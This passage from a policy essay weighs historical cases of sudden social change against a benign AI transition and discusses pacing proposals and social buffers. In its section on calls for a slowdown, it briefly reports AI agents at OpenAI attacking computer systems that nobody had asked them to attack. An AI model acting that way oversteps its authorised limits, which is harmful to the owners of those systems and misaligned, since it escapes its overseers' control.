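| Facebook, US colleges | Months | None | Low | Unchanged | Few | Not needed | Students prone to mental illness | Strong, small effect |
| Go since 2016 | Years | None | None | Mostly kept | Being the best | The same job | Some top players | Weak |

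### Which features track harm

The largest measured harms, in Greenland, Russia and the British Columbia bands with the fewest markers of cultural continuity, fell on people who had little control over the change and few good roles to move into. No community with a lot of control shows harm on that scale, though nobody measured wellbeing in Manus. Having little control does not seem to be enough to cause such harm, since Go players had no say in the arrival of AlphaGo and most kept playing. Lack of control seems to matter most when people also lose their livelihood or their place in the community.

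Speed probably adds to harm that has other causes. Manus changed quickly and, as far as anyone can tell, did not do badly. East Germany also changed within a few years, and its death rate rose only briefly. Slow change can do harm too, as it did to the First Nations, whom governments pressured for generations. The best evidence that speed is harmful comes from the Russian company towns, and even there the effect was modest.

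Money helped the Cherokee children, whose families gained an income and lost nothing. It did not make up for lost job security in China or prevent the rise in suicide in Greenland. Extra income therefore seems to help people when the rest of their lives stays the same, but to be a poor substitute for what they have lost. Large falls in income accompanied serious harm in both Russia and Marienthal, and benign AI would spare most people such a fall.

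Greenland shows that great harm can follow a well-meant programme even without conquest. But the programme involved coercion, so the case can't show whether such harm would occur without it. The Danish plant closures are a better test of this because they harmed workers without any force, although the workers also lost part of their income, which may explain some of the harm.

Several features occurred together so regularly that comparing the cases cannot separate their effects. Alcohol became easier to get as people lost their roles in Greenland and their income in Russia, and the weavers of Marienthal lost their pay and their work at the same time. The Amish and the people of Manus had control, but they also had a shared faith and close neighbours. Deciding together may protect people, or people who already get on well may find it easier to decide together.

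More cases of the same kind would not help much. The six features, from speed to replacement roles, could combine in 64 ways even if each could only be high or low, and the table has 16 rows. A benign AI transition would probably combine rapid change, rising income, little coercion, little collective control and a widespread loss of roles. East Germany comes closest to that combination, but its transition was financed by West Germany, which was richer.

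### The selection problem

Most cases in the table are there because something went wrong or a researcher expected it to, so they are not a fair sample of sudden changes. Suppose 100 societies meet a more powerful one and 20 break down. If scholars write about 15 of those 20 but only 10 of the 80 that adapt, breakdowns will make up 60 percent of the published cases, three times their true share.

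Quiet contacts can leave almost no trace. At an inland site in northern Michigan, archaeologists found iron scissors, glass beads and pieces of kettle, along with charcoal and moose bone that date on average to the 1630s. According to Michigan State University's *Rethinking “contact”* (2026), these goods may have arrived through Indigenous trade networks before any European did. If so, people there took up the products of a technologically stronger society on their own terms, without anyone writing down how it went.

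Dramatic reactions also get more attention than calm ones. Harrison (2015) concludes in *Encountering extraterrestrial intelligence* that newspapers exaggerated the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. A later broadcast about an imaginary nuclear accident frightened about 8 percent of its listeners and led about 1 percent to do anything, yet the press again reported widespread panic.

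Selection can also work in the other direction, because a people that disappears cannot describe what happened to it. Hickman and Boatright (2017) make this point in *Stranger danger* against scholars who stress how many Indigenous societies survived contact. They name the Guanches of the Canary Islands and the Tasmanians as peoples with nobody left to object. Tasmania is a poor example, because thousands of Aboriginal Tasmanians are alive and reject the claim that they died out. Hickman and Boatright also make the opposite error, since their table of encounters between populations, which runs from Europeans and Native Americans to rats and tuataras, lists only encounters that ended badly.

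Official measures such as life expectancy can miss some of the losses in a society that survives. Quillette (2018) reports that the settled !Kung of Ghanzi, in Botswana, lived longer after they took up farming, but began to call themselves by a word meaning "weak or inconsequential people". The anthropologist Mathias Guenther, who noted this, attributed it to comparison with larger neighbouring societies. Ranchers had also taken much of the land around Ghanzi, so comparison may not have been the only cause.

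The best way to avoid selection bias is to list every community that went through a change before looking at how any of them fared. The research on British Columbia's bands, the post-communist countries and the colleges that received Facebook comes close to this. Outcomes differed very widely among the bands and among the countries, and Facebook's average effect was small. None of this research found that everyone suffered greatly, so the famous cases probably make severe harm look more common than it is.

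### Objections to contact as an analogy

Researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have argued about contact analogies for longer than anyone writing about AI. Charbonneau's *Imaginative Cosmos* describes how astronomers embraced the comparison with Columbus but also felt uneasy about it. NASA began its first SETI survey on 12 October 1992, exactly 500 years after Columbus reached the Americas. Discussions of SETI and AI have also long overlapped. Charbonneau's *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (2024) recounts how scientists at the first US–Soviet conference on SETI, in 1971, discussed whether AI would revolutionise the world or destroy it.

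Kathryn Denning, an anthropologist at York University in Toronto, has criticised these analogies. In *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006), she observed that SETI scientists tend to reason from a single historical example, whereas anthropologists compare many cultures and rarely use one situation to predict another. She went further in *Impossible Predictions of the Unprecedented* (2013), judging that stories of direct contact, such as those of Columbus, Cortés and Cook, are probably useless as guides to meeting an alien intelligence.

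One of her reasons is that the stories get the cause of Europe's triumph in the Americas wrong. She attributes it to epidemics, not to a superior civilisation. Another is that the histories are unreliable. Archaeological atlases from the 1970s and 1980s, for instance, gave at least half their coverage to Europe and the Near East and only 13.5 percent to the Americas. She also thinks the comparison can hurt the people it uses as examples. When writers treat a living society as a relic of an earlier stage, they repeat the reasoning that governments have used to resettle such societies by force. In her chapter in *Cosmos and Culture* (2009), she adds that simplified histories most often leave out the people least able to answer back.

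The point about epidemics seriously weakens the contact argument, because it removes the most famous evidence for the second premise, that losing roles and meaning was itself a cause of the harm. The danger to living societies is a reason to write carefully, but it doesn't affect whether a forecast about AI is correct. Her general advice, to study what can be observed instead of elaborating on what cannot, suits AI better than aliens, because researchers can ask people affected by AI, such as translators, how they are doing every year, and nobody can do the same for contact with aliens. Historical cases can suggest what to look for, which is a more modest use than prediction.

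Silliman makes a related objection in *Culture Contact or Colonialism?*. He argues that when archaeologists call colonialism "contact", they draw attention to short encounters and away from the long, unequal relationships that followed. If decades of foreign rule did most of the damage, rather than the meeting with a more capable society, an AI that rules nobody should be less dangerous. But if people gradually lost control of their institutions to AI systems or to the owners of those systems, the same argument would be a reason for concern.

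Some critics want to keep the comparison. David Shorter, Kim TallBear and William Lempert wrote in The Conversation in 2023 that colonial history holds lessons for a meeting with alien life, and that first contact is a long process rather than a single event. That seems right for AI too, which has no single date of arrival.

The conclusion can also depend on which example is chosen. The former American diplomat Michael Michaud proposes the encounter between the United States and Japan as an alternative example to the conquest of the Americas. Japan kept its government and industrialised within a few decades. Although the country as a whole succeeded, the samurai lost their stipends and rank, and some rebelled in 1877.

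### Reasons to expect a milder transition

Benign AI lacks the features that killed the most people in the worst cases. The population of the Americas fell by as much as 90 percent after Europeans arrived, according to Hickman and Boatright's summary. Benign AI would not spread smallpox, bring an army, take people's land or put their children in boarding schools.

It might also do less damage to people's standing. In Greenland's new towns, anyone could see that Danes had the better jobs. If accountants, surgeons and programmers all fall behind machines in the same few years, there is little reason to think less of any one of them. But so far the change has not reached everyone at once, and the people who own AI companies may come to look very much like a group that has won.

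People would also have more help. A Greenlander who spoke no Danish was at a disadvantage, whereas a chatbot can answer most people in their own language. In one trial, a chatbot built for therapy substantially reduced depression. AI could also teach new skills cheaply, although that is worth less if machines soon have the same skills.

### Reasons to expect a harsher one

People in most of the earlier cases could see roughly where they were heading. Greenlanders were moving towards a modern welfare state, and Poles towards an economy like West Germany's. *Culture in the Code* (2026) compares the arrival of AI to the middle, or liminal, stage of a rite of passage, when a person has left one status and not yet entered the next. It places society in that stage now, with old institutions changing and new ones still to appear. The comparison may be too comforting, because a boy at his initiation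 knows what a man is, and the elders around him have been through it. If AI keeps improving, there may be no final stage, and people could have to adjust again before they have finished adjusting the first time.

There may also be no better role to move into. When machines replaced farm workers, many of their children became clerks, nurses and engineers, jobs that were often safer and more respected. An AI that could do the old work and most of the new work would remove that option. Some roles would survive because people want a human in them, as they do in chess, but it is hard to say how many adults could earn respect that way.

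*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a future in which human culture flourishes but matters less and less. It gives the example of Indigenous artists in North America, who produce remarkable work while their societies have little influence over the culture around them. The paper does not call this outcome obviously bad in itself, but warns that people would be much less able to steer their culture. They could be comfortable and still have little collective control, and a lack of such control was the most common feature of the cases that involved severe harm.

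Earlier societies could also learn from outsiders. Plenty Coups sent young Crow to universities, the people of Manus copied an American base, and East Germans had relatives who already knew how a market economy worked. No country has lived through an AI transition, so there is nobody to copy. People who dislike the result may also have nowhere to go. Countries that adopt AI later may be able to learn from those that adopt it first.

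The last difference is that the change could take less than a generation. People at Edward River had decades to adapt to the steel axe. A student today might take the advice of parents and teachers who know no more about the future than the student does, and train for a profession that disappears before the course ends.

Most of the reasons for expecting a milder transition follow from the definition of benign AI, so they hold however the technology develops. The reasons for expecting a harsher one depend mainly on AI continuing to improve quickly until it can do nearly everything. If progress levelled off for twenty years, people would get a settled end state and many new roles. The speed at which AI overtook mathematicians in 2026 is a good reason not to count on such a slowdown.

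### Likely, possible and unsupported harms

The harm best supported by the evidence would fall on working-age people who lose a job they wanted to keep while most people around them still have one. Many would probably become less satisfied with their lives even if they still received full pay, largely because they would lose other people's recognition. Chan and colleagues conclude that the damage from job loss begins immediately and can be permanent. For most people, it would more likely last for years than for life, and it should ease as society stops expecting every healthy adult to do paid work. Older workers would have less time to build something new.

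A smaller group would probably also suffer, even if they kept their jobs. Their self-respect depends on being exceptionally good at something or on being the first to do it. Lee Sedol and some mathematicians have already described such a loss. How long it lasts is unknown, and most of their colleagues may never feel it.

The most serious harm could be to children and adolescents. If AI left many parents idle, ashamed or drinking heavily, their children might suffer most, as in Greenland. The damage might not appear until the late 2040s, and could then persist for decades. Steady family incomes would help protect them, as they did among the Cherokee. The risk is probably greatest in places that are already poor or badly governed, and where outsiders make the decisions.

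Communities could also weaken if people without work withdraw, as they did in Marienthal, or turn to companion chatbots. Deaths among displaced workers could rise somewhat, though the Danish figures probably overstate the risk for people on full pay.

The evidence, including that from Simbo and the Amish, does not support predicting that whole populations will lose the will to live, or stop having children, because machines are more capable than they are. It also does not support predicting deaths on the Russian scale in a country that maintains its incomes, public services and limits on alcohol.

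There is equally little sign that the mere existence of a second intelligence does widespread harm. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) discusses "ontological shock", the disorientation people feel when their ideas about what is real or possible suddenly collapse. Some users may well experience it, but most of the American users in the Elon University survey were generally positive about AI. Harrison's account of how the ideas of Copernicus and Darwin spread suggests that the full effect of such a discovery could take centuries to appear, so a calm first decade would not rule out later harm.

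## Pacing and institutional buffers

Governments and companies could try to prevent these harms by pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development or deployment of a technology. They could also build buffers, which reduce the harm without slowing the change. Most of the debate about pacing in 2026 concerned development, because the people calling for a slowdown mainly feared losing control of AI. How fast people adopt AI matters at least as much as how fast it is developed for harms from lost jobs, lost status and troubled childhoods.

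### Development, deployment and local choice

If AI companies took longer to build more capable systems, they would postpone nearly all the likely harms. These include discouragement among people whose jobs are safe, because in Gans's model a machine can make work feel less worthwhile before any employer has bought one. But slower development would also postpone the benefits, including new medicines.

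Slowing deployment means companies keep building AI systems while employers, schools and hospitals adopt them later or for fewer tasks. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls measures that slow deployment "brakes" and recommends them for the automation of jobs but not for AI use in general. One example is the robot tax that Bill Gates suggested about a decade ago, which would have slowed automation and helped pay for retraining.

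The main advantage of slowing deployment is that governments can be selective. A country could allow AI into drug research immediately and into primary schools slowly, much as Denmark could have sent doctors to Greenland without running down the villages. Slower deployment may also reduce output less than expected. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, warn that rapid deployment could weaken AI's effect on productivity if workers cannot move to new tasks and occupations fast enough.

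Slower deployment could also backfire, because a twenty-year rollout might leave a jobless minority living among employed neighbours for much longer than a five-year rollout would. It would do little to help mathematicians, who became discouraged as soon as they saw what AI could do.

Communities and professions can also set their own pace, as Amish districts do, and as chess organisers do when they ban engines from tournaments. This would give people some of the control they lacked in the worst historical cases. Setting their own pace works only if the group can keep the technology out of the activity. Translators, for example, could all agree to work without AI, but their clients could still use it.

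### The calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They feared that AI's abilities would grow faster than people's capacity to understand and control it. One signatory wrote in a comment published with the statement that AI was advancing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for".

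In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a slowdown, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He also welcomed more time for public deliberation, though this was not his main reason.

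Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but outlined a law that would limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

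In December, Amodei came closer to addressing social adjustment. *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his view that risks to jobs may limit how fast AI spreads in the United States. But he opposed a pause by American companies alone. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a pause only if China joined and others could verify it.

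*The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) describes another limit, proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers would agree not to go beyond certain capabilities until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Because that milestone measures the safety of the systems, the slowdown would end just as a benign AI transition began, when most people could still be unprepared for the loss of their jobs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the related point that safeguards for current AI solve most problems in practice but leave the economic and social effects.

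### How much time the proposals would gain

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated how much difference these measures would make. The table gives its median estimates from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
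|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

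The six-week delay gains little time because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is on hold. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect, and stresses that the estimates for the longer waiting period are highly uncertain.

Lifland argues for a much longer slowdown. He thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, so making the risk very small would take many years. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and development while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without letting China win. The United States could not slow down alone for that long. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that American companies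 are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Lifland's reasons also concern control of AI. But a slowdown of many years would give people time to adjust, whatever its purpose.

The shorter delays, even one of five months, are much shorter than the periods over which the historical harms developed. Russian death rates rose over about five years, and people in post-communist countries took about 25 years to become as satisfied with their lives as comparable people elsewhere. Greenland's suicide rate peaked more than 35 years after the modernization programme began.

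A year or two might be enough for a legislature to set up an income scheme, or for a town to take over services from a large employer. The best study of Russian company towns found fewer deaths where privatisation was slower, so an extra year or two may matter. But that is too short for a 45-year-old to become established in a new profession, or for a society to stop expecting healthy adults to have jobs.

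A pause would also do little for wellbeing if governments did not use it to build and test buffers. Similarly, Amodei wrote in September that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello. Slow institutions need more time to prepare, but they may also fail to use it.

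### An illustration of the cost of delay

Delaying AI could cause deaths by delaying medical advances. The following calculation illustrates the trade-off between those deaths and the harm from a sudden transition, and is not a forecast. It starts with an extreme case in which the AI transition harms the whole world as badly as modernization harmed Greenland.

Greenland's recent suicide rate is about 80 per 100,000 a year higher than the rate recorded in the early twentieth century. Among 8 billion people, the same increase would mean 6.4 million extra deaths a year. If delaying AI by one year reduced this number by a quarter for ten years, it would prevent 1.6 million deaths a year, or 16 million in all.

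About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If the delay also postponed AI's medical benefits by a year, it would break even when AI medicine could prevent this share of one year's deaths:

(8 billion people × 0.0008 extra deaths × 0.25 avoided × 10 years) ÷ (60 million deaths × 1 year of delay) = 16 ÷ 60 ≈ 27%

If AI medicine prevented a larger share of deaths, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. The relevant share is the one AI medicine eventually reaches, even if it gets there gradually. Suppose AI would prevent 10 percent of deaths in its first year, 20 percent in its second and 30 percent from then on. A one-year delay would lower the share prevented by 10 percentage points in each of the first three years, which adds up to 30 percent of one year's deaths.

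The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Assumption changed | Deaths prevented by the delay | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 million | 27% |
| Extra suicides are 8 per 100,000 | 1.6 million | 2.7% |
| The delay prevents 5% of them | 3.2 million | 5.3% |
| The benefit lasts 40 years | 64 million | 107% |
| Only 1 billion people are affected | 2 million | 3.3% |
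| The same benefit requires a two-year delay | 16 million | 13% |

A share above 100 percent means that the delay would save more lives than it cost even if AI could prevent every death.

The starting assumptions favor delay. Even an increase of 8 suicides per 100,000 people would nearly double the world's suicide rate, and no historical case shows that one more year prevents a quarter of the harm. With that smaller increase and a 5 percent reduction in harm, the delay would prevent 320,000 deaths. AI medicine would save more lives than that if it prevented just over 0.5 percent of one year's deaths. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If that prevented half of all deaths, a year's delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, nearly twice the number it would prevent even in the extreme case.

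However, a year's delay to AI might postpone cures by less than a year if clinical trials and manufacturing account for most of the time needed to deliver them. Counting deaths also gives the death of a 22-year-old the same weight as that of a 90-year-old. If preventing a suicide saved 50 years of life and AI medicine added an average of 10 years for each death it prevented, the break-even share in the extreme case would rise from 27 to 133 percent. A treatment for ageing could reverse this, because it might add far more than 10 years.

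The calculation leaves out loneliness, lost purpose and the distress of people who survive, which would probably be much more common than suicide. It also omits the pain that better medicine would relieve and the poverty that faster growth would end. It assumes that AI is benign, so it does not include a lower risk of catastrophe, the main reason people propose a delay. For wellbeing alone, the case for delaying all AI development therefore looks weak. The case for delaying some kinds of deployment is stronger, since medical research could continue.

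### Deliberate limits

Some economists want limits on what AI does, however quickly it develops. In *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, Rodrik (2026) describes asking a chatbot for policies to deal with a shortage of carers. It produced a detailed plan and, when he asked for less conventional ideas, suggested a national care corps and turning empty offices into care districts. Rodrik had expected people to keep the imaginative part of the work, and he was sad and alarmed to see that they might not.

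Rodrik argues that people should not treat the outcome as inevitable, because companies, professions and governments decide how to use AI. He fears that people who hand intellectual work to AI will lose the understanding they gain by doing it. He compares AI to performance-enhancing drugs and thinks people will need deliberate restraint, because AI's benefits are immediate and tempting.

The comparison with doping fits education well, because a student who submits an AI's essay misses the practice the essay was meant to provide. It fits medicine less well, because patients mostly want the right diagnosis, whereas spectators care whether a cyclist won without drugs. A profession that limited AI to protect its members' skills could make its clients worse off, and they would have good reason to object.

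*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, February 2026) calls for broader limits. It comes from the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing economic growth as a goal. It proposes shorter working hours, citizens' assemblies, public or collective control of AI, and "collective self-limitation", in which communities decide together how much is enough. AI would do dangerous and monotonous tasks, leaving people the work they enjoy, such as teaching, caring and research.

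They also compared job satisfaction and meaning in 417 occupations with estimates of each one's exposure to automation. More exposed jobs were less satisfying according to estimates from 2013, but that relationship weakened or even reversed with estimates from 2023. The two sets of estimates covered different technologies, and an exposed job may change without disappearing. Still, the result suggests that employers will not automatically leave people the best work.

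Keeping enjoyable work for humans would sometimes mean charging everyone more for services that a machine could provide cheaply. The wider programme would also require rich countries to change their economies within a few years, so it could itself be abrupt. Brookings' *Building pro-worker AI* suggests a more modest approach, in which governments encourage AI that supports workers, starting in fields such as health care and education.

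### Buffers for an AI transition

The evidence for the benefits of a secure income is good for families with children, mainly from the Cherokee payments, and weaker for adults. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* offers a costed plan to protect US workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Transition insurance is most useful if workers can then find another job, which they may not be able to do if AI keeps improving. Permanent payments to everyone would avoid this problem, but Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* opposes sweeping measures and recommends targeted help, because AI will affect some workers much more than others. Targeting saves money, but workers might have to prove that AI caused their loss, which would bring back some of the uncertainty and shame that a pension avoids.

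The trial in Gramatneusiedl and the experiment with Rohingya refugees provide moderate evidence for guaranteed jobs. O'Neill and colleagues propose using the gains from AI to fund jobs in areas such as mental health support and environmental restoration. They prefer this to a basic income, which they think could create a "meaning vacuum". The main objection is that people may get little recognition for work that everyone knows a machine could do better. The jobs should also be voluntary, since most workers in Jacobs's survey said they would stop working if they could keep their salary. Unpaid roles of a few hours a week might be enough for these people, though the evidence for volunteering comes mostly from retired people.

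The evidence for local self-government is also moderate. It comes mainly from the First Nations of British Columbia, where healthier communities may have found it easier to gain control. Amodei supports a current proposal for federal AI legislation to let states set stricter rules, which would keep some decisions closer to the people they affect. But a state or town can more easily decide how its schools and police use AI than protect an accountant whose clients buy the same service online.

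Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a citizens' assembly representing the whole world. They argue that companies and countries would rather slow down together, but race because they do not trust each other to hold back. An assembly independent of both could help create that trust. However, it would not give most people any more direct influence over their own town or workplace.

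The evidence for membership organisations as buffers is weak, because the best-known evidence comes from the disputed study of mass privatisation. The clearest current proposal involves unions. Hoffman, Kinder and Puentes (2025), in *How workers can shape the use of generative AI in the workplace*, say workers should negotiate for advance notice and consultation when employers introduce AI, and that companies should have incentives to keep staff, such as taxes or shorter working weeks. But fewer than 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and Brookings researchers found that the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to be members. A workplace union may also disappear along with the jobs. Sports clubs, congregations and neighbourhood groups do not depend on an employer, though in Marienthal many clubs lost members even after cutting their fees.

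Children need particular protection, because childhood neglect and abuse strongly predicted suicidal thoughts in Greenland. The evidence that restricting AI would protect them is much weaker. In October 2025 US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors. A ban might prevent a generation from growing up dependent on chatbots, but no trial has followed children for long enough to show whether such dependence is a serious danger. A ban would also require age checks and might deter companies from offering helpful chatbots. Schools could introduce AI tutors at different times so that researchers could compare their pupils, as researchers compared students when Facebook reached colleges at different times. If the greatest danger to children is that their parents lose work and start drinking, then steady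 family incomes, treatment for alcohol problems and good child services would probably do more than any rule about chatbots.

A legal right to opt out has the least direct evidence. Amish life shows that people can do well without many modern technologies, but the Amish do without them as a group. In 2023 voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva added a right to digital integrity to the canton's constitution, including a right to an offline life. A similar right for AI could guarantee access to a human teacher, doctor or official. It would be expensive to provide if few people used it, and of limited value to a teenager whose friends all talk to AI companions. Letting schools, congregations or towns opt out together would partly solve that problem, but it would bind people who disagreed, including children who could not move away.
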